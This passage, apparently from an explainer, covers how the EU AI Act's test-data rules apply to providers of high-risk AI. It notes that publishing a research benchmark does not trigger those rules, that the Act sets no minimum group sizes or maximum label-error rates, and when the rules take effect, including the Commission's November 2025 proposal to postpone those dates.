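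These duties apply to the company that puts the system on the market, and publishing a benchmark for research doesn't trigger them. The Act also defines test data as data for an independent evaluation of the system, a definition that would be hard to apply to the brain scans. It sets no minimum number of items per group and no maximum rate of wrong labels, so providers and regulators will have to decide case by case what is representative enough.

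The Act, as passed in 2024, set these rules to apply from 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Providers should check the current text of the Act for the date that applies to them.
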